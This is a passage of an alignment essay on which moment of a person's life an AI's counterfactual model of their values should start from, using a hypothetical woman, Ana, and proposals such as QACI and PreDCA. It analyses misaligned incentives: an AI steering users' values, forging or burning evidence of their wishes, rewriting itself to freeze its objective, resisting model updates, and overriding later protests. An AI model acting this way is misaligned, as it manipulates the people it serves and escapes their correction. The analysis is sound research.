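# Which moment of a person's life should an AI's counterfactual model of their values start from?

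## What it means to start from one moment of a person's life

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act on the aims and values of the people they serve. The usual method treats those values as fixed. Developers gather people's judgements, fit a model to them and train the system to score well by that model. But over twenty years someone may lose their faith, take up a cause or stop caring about money, and an AI that talks with them every day may be part of the reason. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), most work in the field focuses on which values an AI should match and leaves out how the AI helps form them.

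One family of proposals tries to avoid this by requiring the AI to act on what the person would have valued or decided had the AI not acted, because the AI cannot influence that version of the person. The designer still has to choose which version of the person to start from: the person on the day the AI begins work, the same person years earlier and in better health, or the older person they would have become.

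### Why refer to a life without the AI

Suppose an AI's objective is to maximize a person's total satisfaction over time. It can raise the total by improving the person's circumstances or by changing the person into someone easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom an AI can expose to conspiracy theories. At first Bob rates the exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates each further exposure at +100. The AI's total is −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and positive from the third, so over three or more steps its best plan is to convert him. The AI's objective therefore creates an influence incentive, which means that changing the person's values is part of the AI's best plan.

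Existing AI systems are persuasive enough to raise this worry. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 out-persuaded humans 64.4% of the time when given basic demographic facts about people. It also cites one in which short conversations with an AI weakened deeply held conspiracy beliefs by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Current systems are considerably more capable than those tested.

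A thought experiment in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the case for a counterfactual target. If a new AI's task is to pursue whatever goal someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what that goal is. If the task is to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, the AI can write the note itself. If the task is to pursue the goal the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody turned the AI on, the AI can still write a note, but it gains nothing by doing so, because its own note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

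Armstrong and colleagues call a target "uninfluenceable" when it depends only on facts about the world and the AI's job is to discover them. To build one, they pick a default policy π, such as doing nothing, and define the probability that R is the right goal as

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h), summed over all histories h.

Here μ is the world the AI is in, and h is one complete way events could unfold there. The AI's actual actions do not appear on the right-hand side.

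They also tested the idea on a small grid, where an AI plays a child who can ask a parent which career to choose. Reaching the money scores 10 if the right career is banking, reaching the stethoscope scores 1 if it is medicine, and each step subtracts 0.1. In one version, the AI knows that both parents would answer "doctor". The ordinary learner never asked, so its objective stayed half banker and half doctor. It walked to the money, which scored 4.9 under that mixed objective but −0.1 under the true one. The AI with the counterfactual target went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

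Recording a person's values once, as with the envelope from an hour ago, also puts them beyond the AI's influence, but it risks lock-in, where the AI keeps serving, or keeps the person in, values they would otherwise have left behind. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences, the best plan by that record is to keep feeding him the theories and to pull him back if he drifts away from them. Tomašev and colleagues find a similar effect in a mathematical model of a population. Each assistant draws its user towards its own running record of the user's values, and a pull of constant strength can hold whole groups to values that no longer suit their circumstances. A model of what the person would have valued leaves room for whatever growth would have happened anyway.

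Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, score an AI's actions as if the user's preferences had developed as they would under a default action. The AI then cannot raise its score by changing those preferences, but it may still change them as a side effect. The method is therefore safe only where preferences are robust to unintended disturbances.

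### Ana, and some terms

Ana, a hypothetical woman, decides at 45, in good health, to use her savings to fund a nature reserve. When an AI starts managing her affairs at 62, she has had untreated depression for two years and has lost interest in the reserve. Without the AI, at 75 she would care most about living near her family.

A time-slice is a person at one moment or over one short period, with the beliefs, values and wishes they have then. Ana at 45, at 62 and at 75 are three time-slices. Activation is when the AI begins to act in the world and could begin to affect the person, which for Ana is at 62. The no-AI path is the course her life and values would have taken if the AI had not acted. The counterfactual model is the AI's model of what she would have valued or decided on that path.

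Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that talk of time-slices ignores the practical unity that makes someone one person, and that there is no agreed way to weigh past slices against present and future ones. Philosophers of personal identity have two measures of how closely a person's slices are related. Psychological connectedness is the number and strength of direct links, such as memories, intentions and values, between a person at two times, and it comes in degrees. Psychological continuity is an unbroken chain of strong connections from each time to the next, which can hold even when the two ends share little. Ana's life is continuous from 45 to 75, though her main concern has changed by 75.

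### Three settings

"Use her values as of 62" sounds like a complete instruction. It leaves two of three settings open:

- the anchor date, which is the date of the time-slice from which the AI's model of the person starts;
- the run, meaning how far the AI carries the model forward from the anchor date, which may be no distance at all;
- the evaluating self, which is the time-slice whose values score an outcome, whenever that outcome occurs.

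Suppose an AI is deciding whether to buy a small house in Ana's family's town now, for her to move into at 75. Two specifications both start from Ana at 62 and run the model forward to 75. They share this anchor date and every forecast about her life, but use different evaluating selves. The first uses Ana at 62, who has no interest in the house, so the purchase is an expense with no benefit and the AI leaves the savings alone. The second uses Ana at 75, and the purchase scores very well.

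Carroll and colleagues express this difference as a choice between two sums. They use θ for a person's state of mind (preferences, beliefs, emotions) and θ₀ for that state at the start. The initial reward evaluates every step using θ₀ and adds up the results. The natural shifts reward evaluates each step using the states of mind the person could have had by then if the AI had done nothing, weighted by their probability. Both sums begin from θ₀, but they differ as soon as the person would have changed without the AI acting.

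The choice of anchor date also has little effect by itself. If a model starts from Ana at 45 and replays her actual life, it goes through her depression and reaches the same Ana at 62 and at 75. For an anchor date of 45 to make a difference, the designer has to stop the model there, make Ana at 45 the evaluating self, or have the model follow a life in which she never falls ill. The last option adds a second counterfactual to the AI's absence, and the designer has to justify it separately.

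### What "had the AI not acted" can mean

Earlier events caused the AI to act, so there are two ways to imagine that it didn't. We can disconnect the action from its causes and leave the past as it was, or keep the causal links and change the past so that it explains why the AI didn't act. In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) show with an arithmetic example that these two readings can give different answers. X equals a background value, Y equals X plus a second background value, and Z equals X plus Y plus a third background value. If we observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, the background values must be 1, 1 and −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3?

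If we cut Y off from its causes and set it to 3, X stays at 1 and Z is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. If we instead leave the equations alone, something earlier must have been different for Y to be 3, and there are many candidates. If X was 2, Z is 4. If X and Y's own background value were both 1.5, Z is 3.5. If only Y's background value changed, Z is 3 again. Cutting therefore gives one value for Z, while the value we get by revising the past depends on which earlier change we assume.

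Ordinary language does not settle which reading a speaker means, since psychologists cited by von Kügelgen and colleagues have found that people switch between the two depending on context. Asking for the "closest" possible world does not settle it either. As *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out, an intervention in a causal model changes only what is downstream of it, but in models built on the philosopher David Lewis's idea of closest worlds, the nearest alternative may have a different past.

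In *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, Stuart Armstrong, who also co-wrote the envelope example, illustrates the ambiguity with a murder trial. A journalist who is testifying blurts out that the accused took part in a street brawl, and the judge orders the jury to reason as if he had not. On the causal reading, a juror assumes that the accused wasn't in the brawl but changes nothing that led up to it. The juror still remembers the journalist's outburst and the judge's order, which now need another explanation, perhaps a conspiracy, and that would suggest the accused is innocent. On the evidential reading, the juror also has to explain evidence from before the brawl. If the accused has the tattoo of a gang whose members all took part, the juror might conclude that a mad tattooist gave it to him.

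Armstrong considers two repairs. The juror could imagine a world changed as little as possible, including in what the juror has observed, which requires some measure of distance between worlds. Or a juror who saw the brawl in person could reason like an ordinary juror who knew nothing about it. Armstrong concludes that naming an event and saying it did not happen does not define a counterfactual.

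The standard procedure that von Kügelgen and colleagues set out for the cutting approach avoids the conspiracy more simply, however. The procedure is to infer the background conditions from everything that really happened, make the cut, and then work out again everything that follows from it. The journalist's outburst is a consequence of the brawl, so removing the brawl also removes the outburst and leaves nothing for a conspiracy to explain. Armstrong's juror goes wrong by making the cut but still treating the consequences of the removed event as evidence.

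The choice of reading matters a great deal for Ana. Suppose her family switched the AI on because they had watched her give up on everything. If we revise the past to explain the AI's absence, the most likely reason is that her family had nothing to worry about, because Ana at 62 was well and still planning her reserve. A designer who deliberately chose Ana at 62 would then get something close to Ana at 45, because of a detail about who switched the AI on. If the AI were absent for a different reason, such as the manufacturer going bankrupt, Ana would still be depressed at 62.

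From here on, "had the AI not acted" therefore has the cutting sense. Ana's life up to activation stays as it was, including her depression. The AI never acts, and everything after activation follows from her circumstances without it. Her conversations with the AI, and any change of heart they caused, come after the cut and are therefore excluded. Carroll and colleagues use nearly the same baseline when they measure influence against a policy of always doing nothing. But a silent AI could still affect Ana, who might wait for its advice if she knew it was running, so the cut belongs at activation.

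### Three answers for Ana

If the model starts from Ana at 62 and goes no further, the AI will act on her wishes at that age, when she would give up the reserve and has not replaced it with anything. This is the default, and it means the designer doesn't have to decide which of her years counts most. But it also treats the views she has held during two years of illness as her settled ones.

If we start from Ana at 45 and let her judge, the savings go to the reserve. This approach resembles substituted judgement in medicine, where someone decides for a patient who cannot, based on what the patient would have chosen. Ana's resolution is weaker than a self-binding directive, an instruction a person gives in advance to override wishes they expect to have later. She decided what the money was for but did not ask anyone to ignore her if she changed her mind.

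The remaining answer is to start at 62, run the model along the no-AI path and let Ana at 75 judge. The savings then go towards a home near her family, based on a forecast of thirteen years that will never happen. How much weight that forecast deserves depends partly on why she would have changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish learning and reflection, which leave a person's preferences better informed, from drift, adaptation to circumstances and deliberate changes of value, which may not. By 75, Ana might have learned what she had wanted all along, or she might have got used to a more limited life.

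## Starting from the person as they are when the AI is switched on

If a designer doesn't specify a date, the AI will normally start from the person as they are when it is switched on, since that is the person whose messages it reads and whose behaviour it observes. For Ana, that means starting at age 62.

The default still needs a definition that a program can use. Researchers who have tried to write one specify the date in different ways. Stuart Armstrong makes the date an input to a formula. Tamsin Leake, who founded a scheme built on hypothetical questions, marks it with a pair of computer files. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, has the AI infer it from cause and effect.

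### Where the date enters

Armstrong's agenda is to construct a utility function, a rule that scores every possible world, for a human H at or around a time t. He would build it from partial preferences, his term for comparisons a person makes in their head between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor.

At any moment Ana has only one or two of these in mind. Including those she has in mind over a few days adds more, but still far too few. The AI therefore works out how she would react at time t to many short questions, which Armstrong calls one-step hypotheticals. They have to be short because a long scenario can create a preference she didn't already have. For the same reason, a wish such as "if I hear a convincing argument for X, I want to come to favour X" counts only if a brief argument would be enough to convince her.

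The AI then groups similar preferences, extends each group to unfamiliar situations, weights each group by how strongly she holds those preferences, and adds the groups together. Her preferences about her own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, raise or lower the weights of the others.

The date t determines Ana's state of mind when she is asked the questions, and the rest of the procedure only processes her reactions. The formula doesn't require t to be the moment of activation, so a designer could set it to her 45th birthday. Armstrong argues that an AI with a good theory of how people change could use what someone wants now as evidence of what they would have wanted at t.

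The procedure does correct some mistakes. If someone wants to date a particular person because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected, the AI keeps the wish for happiness and respect but steers them away from the relationship. Similarly, if Ana had dropped the reserve because she wrongly believed the council had refused permission, the AI would correct for that belief. But if she has simply stopped caring, there is no false belief to correct, and her indifference is included in the sum unless she also wishes she still cared.

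Leake's scheme, the question-answer counterfactual interval or QACI, fixes the date by an event:

1. A program generates a very large file of random data, the "question", and sends it to Ana's computer.
2. Ana opens the file, thinks for a day and sends back a file of her own, the "answer". The AI does nothing until it arrives.
3. The rest of the AI starts to run. Its goal depends on what Ana would have sent back if the question had been different, for instance if it had asked her for a utility function that represents human values.

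The random data lets the AI locate Ana, but contains no information about her values. Hardly anything else in the universe will match it, so the AI can search its model of the world for the place and time where the file appears, and find Ana there. The AI then applies the cutting kind of counterfactual by swapping the file for another text and working out what she would have replied.

A day is not long enough to write down human values, so Leake uses the answer to one query as the question for the next. Every query starts with the same Ana on the same morning. She remembers nothing of the earlier queries and has only the text they produced. A chain of a million queries would contain more than 2,700 years of thinking, with Ana aging no more than a day in any of them.

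Leake and Persson, who wrote out the mathematics of the scheme, bound the question's date by giving the AI one body of data from before the question existed and another from after the question but before the launch. A hypothesis about where the question sits in history counts only if it places the question between the two. They also worry that a hostile agent could make its own copies of the file so that the search finds those instead, so where several moments match, the AI takes the one closest in time.

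Kosoy's proposal, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), does not specify a calendar date. The AI considers many hypotheses about the universe and works out which agents exist under each. It then looks for its precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from ever existing. Ana is a precursor if she could have stopped anyone from building or running the AI. The AI discards hypotheses with suspicious precursors, which may describe simulations set up to fool it, and identifies the humans among the precursors in the remaining hypotheses. It then infers what those humans were trying to achieve and pursues that.

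The inference favours simple explanations. If a shopper takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a mixed basket, "she likes red things" is a better guess than "she wanted exactly those four items in that order".

Ana remains a precursor after the AI has begun talking to her, so being a precursor does not determine the date. Kosoy addresses this in a later version of the proposal, published in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). In that version, the AI is switched on in a room with its user, who sees everything it outputs, while it sees much of what they do. The AI can identify the user because no other agent is in such a tight causal loop with it. It then finds the point on the user's timeline where its own influence begins, and learns their goals only from the part before that point.

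"Before the AI" sets a cutoff but doesn't pick out one moment in a person's life. Ana planned the reserve and later lost interest in it, and the AI has to find one utility function that covers both periods. Kosoy starts with the simplest model, in which a person is a single agent, and complicates it only if it fails. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy accepts that preferences that change over time may force an extension, but thinks it possible that a person's successive selves would cooperate closely enough to behave as one agent. Unless someone shows that they would, the cutoff gives Ana's values at 62 no priority over her values at 45.

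### What speaks for this date

The evidence about Ana is freshest at activation. It includes last week's messages, this month's bank statements, and accounts from a doctor who has just seen her and relatives who spoke to her yesterday. The evidence about Ana at 45 consists of some letters and what people remember after seventeen years, and there will be none about Ana at 75 on the no-AI path.

The designers can also ask her about her values. No earlier or later version of her can correct a misunderstanding or answer a question that nobody thought of before. This advantage is short-lived, because any conversation with the AI once it is running may change her. That is why QACI puts the question and the answer before the launch.

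Starting from Ana as she is when the AI is switched on also doesn't guarantee that she will keep a say in what it does. Kosoy lists as a weakness of PreDCA that once the AI is confident it has identified the user and their goals, its plans will defer to the user only as far as those goals require. Suppose Ana recovers and, at 64, tells the AI that it has misread her. If its model starts from Ana at 62, the AI will treat her protest as evidence about what she wanted two years ago, and as rather weak evidence, because she has changed since then.

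The most important safety argument for this starting point is that the AI cannot change the past, just as it cannot change what was written in the envelope an hour ago. This removes the AI's most obvious reason to manipulate Ana, though Carroll and colleagues prove that a fixed initial standpoint can still reward an AI for influencing people.

### Tampering with the evidence

An AI has no direct access to the past, so it has to reconstruct Ana's wishes from what exists now, such as photographs, emails or the things she bought for her house. In discussions of PreDCA, one reader pointed out that this allows two kinds of attack, erasing evidence and planting false evidence.

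Defenders of the proposal reply that events leave traces in many places, that destroying or forging evidence leaves traces too, and that an AI clever enough to be dangerous could piece together what happened. The reader was not satisfied, because blowing up many things at once may well destroy more evidence than anyone can recover from elsewhere, and nobody has put a bound on how much.

Whether the AI has any reason to do this depends on whether its objective is tied to Ana's wishes or to the record of them. Suppose the AI thinks it equally likely that, when it was switched on, she wanted her savings given to her brother or kept in the bank. A sealed letter in her desk would show which she wanted. Giving the money away scores 10 if that was her wish, keeping it scores 6 if that was her wish, and the wrong choice scores 0.

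If the AI never opens the letter, its best plan is to give the money away, for an expected score of 5. If it reads the letter first, it will score 10 half the time and 6 the other half, which averages 8. Burning the letter therefore lowers its expected score by 3 points. Forging a new one gains it nothing, as in the envelope example.

Suppose the designer had written "follow the instructions in the letter in Ana's desk". Forging a letter with instructions to make the gift would then be worth 10 for certain. The same is true if the objective is defined as the output of a program that reads her files. So the claim that the AI cannot alter the past holds up only if the objective is about the past itself and the AI reasons about it correctly.

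Even then, the evidence may be lost by accident, or a relative who hopes to inherit may doctor it. An honest AI would then serve the wrong version of Ana without meaning to. A copy of the records that neither the AI nor the family can change would help with both problems, and the easiest time to make it would be just before activation.

### Serving whoever she is now

Instead of fixing a date, the AI could serve Ana at 62 while she is 62, and Ana at 70 when she is 70. Dai (2010), in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, gave a reason to think this arrangement would not last.

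Dai was writing about populations. An AI that maximizes the satisfaction of everyone who ever exists might kill the people alive today and create new ones who are easier to please. If it instead counts only the people who exist when it makes each decision, creating contented new people no longer helps, but its objective changes as people are born and die. The AI can predict this change, and the preferences of the people alive today are better satisfied if it keeps serving them than if it switches to serving others. It would therefore rewrite itself to serve the people who existed at a fixed time T0, the moment of the rewriting.

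The argument also applies to one person if we replace births and deaths with changes of mind. Suppose an AI always acts on Ana's current values and applies them to the whole future. When Ana is 62, the AI predicts that if it keeps this rule, it will one day spend her savings on the house near her family. Ana at 62 sees only the expense, so let that future score −5. If the AI freezes its objective now, the money stays where it is and the score is 0, so it freezes the objective.

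So the designer who wanted an AI that keeps up with Ana still gets a fixed anchor date, and one the designer didn't choose. T0 is the moment when the AI is first able to rewrite itself and notices the advantage of doing so, which could be the day it is activated or four years later.

Mitchell Porter, a commenter on Dai's post, replied that an AI would have to be badly programmed to do this. An objective that changes with time is a different function from one frozen at its first value, and the two give different scores to the same future. An AI with the changing objective would therefore lose by swapping it for the frozen one. He added that the phrase "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on time.

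Ana's case illustrates Porter's point. Suppose the objective adds up Ana's rating, at each age, of that period of her life. The house may still score −5 at 62, but if it scores 10 at 75, keeping the rule gives a total of 5 and freezing it gives 0, so the AI has no reason to rewrite anything.

Dai and Porter are both right, but about different objectives. If the AI judges the entire future by Ana's present values, and does the same the next day with the values she has then, it will want to stop itself from switching to her later values. It won't want to if its score instead adds up how satisfied Ana is at each later age, by the values she has at that age. But this second design has the problem Dai started with, because the AI can raise its score by making Ana easier to please at 75.

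Armstrong tried to get around this in the comments on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*. He suggested that the AI judge each decision only by its effect on how well things go by people's current values, ignoring any effect on the values themselves. If a decision changed someone's values, the AI would use the new ones for its next decision. Justin Shovelain asked what would stop the AI from immediately changing itself to care permanently about the current values, since that change would score very highly by those values. Armstrong conceded that the idea did not work as he had hoped.

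So an objective that follows the person needs protection against freezing and steering their values, while a fixed date stays where the designer put it. This is a good reason to fix some date, but it supports Ana at 45 just as well as Ana at activation.

### How much a fixed date locks in

One commenter in Dai's thread described a friend who, while addicted to heroin, really did prefer it to a normal life, even though he could see that he was failing out of school and wasting away. She feared that if an AI follows people's preferences wherever they go, everyone might end up in a similar state after enough small steps. But holding to the preferences of people living today would leave no room for growth.

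The usual answer to the second half of her dilemma is that a fixed set of values can allow for later ones. Somebody who thinks "I may see this differently in ten years, and then you should do what I want then" has left part of the decision to their later self, and an AI that serves them as they are today will respect that. Armstrong points out that many values also depend on facts. A person may want to be an anarchist if, and only if, anarchism turns out to make people flourish. They can then change their politics without changing their underlying utility function. A fixed date rules out only changes that the person at that date would not have endorsed, even after learning everything relevant.

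Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, accepts that the lock-in would not be crudely narrow, because the users would want to leave many decisions to future humanity, but worries about what else would be locked in. PreDCA extracts values from messy behaviour rather than starting from a small set that people understand and agree on, and this could leave an "indelible fingerprint on the future". The theory is supposed to separate what people value from their mistakes, but some biases are so common and systematic that even a very good theory might classify them as values. Soto thinks the consequences could be awful.

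Soto reads Kosoy as believing that some lock-in is inevitable, so we should look for the best one available. Leake goes further and thinks it is desirable that QACI locks in the user's values. Both positions are easier to hold when the user is in good shape at the moment the AI is switched on. Ana is not, and the provision for later selves is weakest in her case. Hopelessness is a common part of depression, and Ana at 62 may not expect ever to feel differently, or care what she will want if she does. An AI that looked only at her last two years would see someone who turns down invitations, ignores her post and has no plans. The simplest explanation is that she wants to be left alone, and the AI would have little reason to look for another.

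### When exactly is activation?

Companies tend to release AI systems in stages and then keep changing them, so activation may not be the single event assumed so far. Suppose Ana begins asking a company's assistant for recipes at 58. Her bank starts using the same model to flag unusual spending when she is 60, the assistant gets control of her savings when she is 62, and the company replaces the underlying model when she is 64. Any of these could count as the day the AI was switched on.

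The candidate definitions of activation give different results, so a specification that doesn't define it leaves most of what matters in Ana's case undecided. If activation is when the AI could begin to affect her, then the recipes count, and the default is Ana at 58, not yet ill and still meaning to build her reserve. If it is when the AI gets the power to act on her behalf, the default is Ana at 62.

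Defining the date by influence, as Kosoy does, is more principled, but it gives no clear date for a product that millions of people use. The AI might first influence Ana through a neighbour who repeats its advice, before she has typed a word to it. If every causal effect counts, however small, the date moves back towards the first time anyone ran the model.

A workable definition of when the AI's influence starts needs a threshold. To tell the user apart from other people, Kosoy suggests measuring how much information the AI's actions carry about what each person observes, and picking the person for whom the connection is strongest. The start of influence could similarly be dated to the first time this connection passes a certain level. Somebody would have to choose that level, and for Ana the choice could decide between 58 and 62.

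Updates make the problem worse. Ana at 64 is a precursor of the new model if she could have prevented its release, but by then she has lived with the old model for years. If every update resets the anchor date, the new model's starting point includes whatever the old model did to her values. Resetting also amounts to serving her current values, only refreshed less often, so Dai's argument applies again. An old model that judges the future by Ana's values at 62 has a reason to prevent the update, or to keep her values the same until the new model arrives.

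If updates do not reset the starting date, the AI's starting point becomes more outdated each year. After twenty years of updates, the AI would be working from a past self about as distant as Ana at 45 is from Ana at 62, and it would have lost the advantage of fresh evidence.

Keeping one date through every update still looks like the better choice. A careful record from before her first real contact with the system can preserve much of the evidence, whereas no one knows how to remove years of an AI's influence from a person afterwards. QACI suits this approach because a later version could keep using the original question and answer. The record would be free of this system's influence, though other companies' systems may already have influenced her.

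### An instant or a window

Even with an exact date, a single moment is an unreliable sample of what someone values. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this unreliability in *Moral Change or Noise?* by showing people pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and asking which patient should get the only available organ. The patients differed in eight respects, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they stood to gain, how much they used to drink and their record of violent crime.

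Each session had 60 such choices. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and details reordered so that people would not recognize them. The five sessions ran over up to two weeks. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results are for those 404.

On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. These changes were not pure chance. People were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient and least consistent when there were many things to trade off. People who considered more of the details were also less consistent, as were people who took longer to decide, though to a smaller degree.

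Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checked how well the models agreed. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

The instability made people harder to predict. The researchers compared the 153 participants whose answers and fitted models were both unsteady with the 147 who were steady in both. Models trained on one person's own choices had an error rate that was 16 percentage points higher on average for the unsteady group. With a language model trained on everybody's choices together, the difference was 5 points, although that model did worse for every group. For the unsteady participants, models also tended to get worse over time, and this was clear for three of the four sessions that the researchers used as a starting point.

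A single instant is therefore a bad starting point. Suppose Ana gives her usual answer to a hard question 80% of the time. An AI that asks once will get an unusual answer one time in five. If her answers on different days are independent, the majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time and the majority of five about 6%. QACI is especially vulnerable to this problem because every query in the chain restarts from the same day, so if Ana slept badly the night before, she answers all million queries after a bad night's sleep. Leake has suggested using longer intervals, or picking at random from many intervals. Either would make the model start from a period of time rather than an instant.

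The window should end at activation, because any time after that would include whatever the AI had done to her, though Armstrong's phrase "at or around" t might suggest a stretch on both sides. He notes that a short window gives too much weight to passing urges, while a long one lets in more drift and manipulation. Several weeks of questions, on different days and at different hours, would correct for tiredness and passing moods.

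Averaging would not correct for Ana's depression, because it removes only the errors that vary within the window, and her illness affects every day in it. A window that reached back beyond the illness would have to be more than two years long. It would mix Ana at 62 with an earlier Ana rather than describe her at 62 more accurately, and the proportions would depend on the designer's arbitrary choice of how far back to go.

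The kidney study is also little help with changes of that size. When someone answers differently on Thursday than on Monday, the cause may be noise or the start of a real change of view. Some participants came to rely on fewer details as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what they thought, and Keswani and colleagues say that it is impossible to tell which from choices alone. Noise and real change look much the same over two weeks, but they should be distinguishable over decades, because real changes can add up while noise stays at about the same level.

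We also can't extrapolate the weak decline in agreement from days to years, because it might level off within a month or continue for the rest of a person's life. The participants were also laypeople making imaginary decisions about strangers, which is different from deciding what to do with their own savings. Changing answers may only mean that a person found kidney allocation hard, and someone who gave the same answer in all five sessions may still lose her faith ten years later. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods, but they have not measured them.

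## How far a past or future self can still speak for the person

The fact that Ana is the same person at 45, 62 and 75 doesn't settle which age the model should start from. Her brother might argue that the plan she made for the reserve at 45 should stand because she made it and the savings are hers. But the same argument would support her indifference at 62 and the house she would want at 75. We need to know what makes all three of them Ana, and whether that gives any of them a right to decide for the others.

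### From memories to chains

In 1694 the philosopher John Locke gave the best-known answer, that someone is the same person as long as their consciousness reaches back to what they did before. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* explains, he distinguished the person from both the body and the soul. If a prince's consciousness moved into a cobbler's body, the person in that body would be the prince. Locke cared about this because we hold persons responsible for their actions. He thought that if Socrates awake has no consciousness of what Socrates did asleep, punishing him for it is as unfair as punishing a man for what his twin did.

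Scholars still disagree about what Locke meant by consciousness, and *Locke on Personal Identity* (Weinberg 2011) lists memory as one of several readings. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid attacked the memory reading in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). He imagined a boy who is beaten at school for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy flag in his first battle as an officer, and becomes a general late in life. The officer remembers the beating, but the general remembers only the flag and has completely forgotten the beating.

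If memory makes someone the same person over time, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. That is impossible, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Reid also thought Locke had confused identity with the evidence for it. My memory of doing something is evidence that I did it, but it doesn't make me the person who did it.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit kept the spirit of Locke's view and repaired it in two ways. He counted other direct links besides memory, such as the link between an intention and the act that later carries it out, or the persistence of a belief, desire or character trait. He also let the links form chains, which led him to distinguish connectedness from continuity. For Parfit, connectedness is strong when there are at least half as many direct links as hold from one day to the next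 in the lives of nearly all actual people. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

The general does not remember the orchard, but every day of his life has strong links to the day before, so a chain leads back to the boy. On this view, a past person is me if we are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and the chain has not split into branches. Parfit says he is the same person he was twenty years ago, although he is no longer strongly connected to that earlier self. He considers connectedness more important than continuity, in theory and in practice.

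### Losing 3% a year

If Ana loses 3% of her remaining direct links to any given day with each year that passes, she has 0.97ⁿ of the original links left after n years.

| Years apart | Links remaining | Ana's ages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | |
| 13 | 67% | 62 and 75 |
| 17 | 60% | 45 and 62 |
| 20 | 54% | |
| 30 | 40% | 45 and 75 |

Ana loses less than 0.01% of her psychological connections in a single day, so each day is strongly connected to the next and her continuity holds for all thirty years from 45 to 75. But after about 23 years, fewer than half of the connections she had at 45 remain. If the number of connections she keeps from one day to the next is typical, Ana at 75 is therefore not strongly connected to Ana at 45.

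If an AI uses continuity as its standard, Ana at 45 is fully the same person as Ana at 75, so the AI has no reason to trust an anchor date less because it is old. An AI that uses connectedness will treat Ana at 45 as a weaker guide to Ana at 62, and weaker still to Ana at 75.

The constant rate is a simplification. People forget most of an ordinary day within weeks, while a conviction can last for life, so a realistic curve would drop steeply and then flatten out. It might even rise again. If Ana recovers at 64, she may have more in common with her 45-year-old self than she did at 62.

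Counting links also gives them all equal weight, so remembering a colleague's name counts as much as wanting to build the reserve. Ana at 62 could keep 60% of her links to Ana at 45 but none of those that matter for her savings, which would make the total a poor guide to this decision. It would be better to ask which relevant values have survived, and the answer can differ from one subject to another. Ana at 45 may still be a reliable guide to whom Ana at 62 trusts with her money, but not to what she wants to do with it.

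### Dividing a person

Parfit's claim that psychological relations matter more than identity rests on a thought experiment he took from the philosopher David Wiggins. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) imagines that surgeons divide his brain and put each half into a new body. Two people wake up, and both have his character and seem to remember his life. Parfit asks whether he has survived as neither of them, as one, or as both.

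It is hard to believe that he has survived as neither person. People have lived on with half their brain destroyed, so he would presumably survive if only one of the transplants worked. As Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" He can't be just one of them either, since they are exactly alike and nothing could make him the left one rather than the right one. And if he is both, two people who could live at opposite ends of the earth are one person.

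Parfit's solution is to stop asking which of the two resulting people he is. His relation to each contains everything he would care about in ordinary survival, and the only difference is that there are two of them. Regarding the operation as death would be like refusing a drug that doubles your lifespan because you think taking it would kill you. So what matters is the psychological relation, and most of the relations involved come in degrees, whereas identity is all or nothing.

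The American philosopher David Lewis replied that there were two people all along, who shared the same stages before the split. If so, identity may still be what matters. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* notes that this view usually comes with the disputed claim that people consist of temporal parts, as a football match consists of two halves.

A counterfactual model also creates a fork. From 62 onwards, the real Ana lives with the AI and the modelled Ana lives without it. Only the real Ana exists, so there is no question of how many people there are. But an unbroken chain links each of them to Ana at 62, so continuity can't determine which of them should speak for her at 75.

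In the 3% example, the real Ana and the modelled Ana each keep 67% of their links to Ana at 62 by the time they are 75. If they lose their links independently, they share 0.67 × 0.67, or about 45%, of them, as little as two points in one life 26 years apart. The real Ana at 75 would then have less in common with the modelled Ana of the same age than with her own 62-year-old self. The true overlap is probably higher, since both women grow old in the same family and may acquire the same new concerns. But a model can follow the no-AI path perfectly and still describe someone quite unlike the woman the AI serves.

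### Closeness and authority

The relation between a person's present self and a past or future self can matter a great deal without giving either authority over the other. Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, asks whether a rational person must care equally about every part of their future. The usual reason for saying yes is that every part is equally theirs. Parfit compares this to saying that all your relatives are equally your relatives. In one sense this is true even of the birds outside your window, since you and they share distant ancestors, but nobody concludes that birds or cousins should inherit as much as children. He argues that it is likewise not irrational to care less about a future self whose links to you are weaker.

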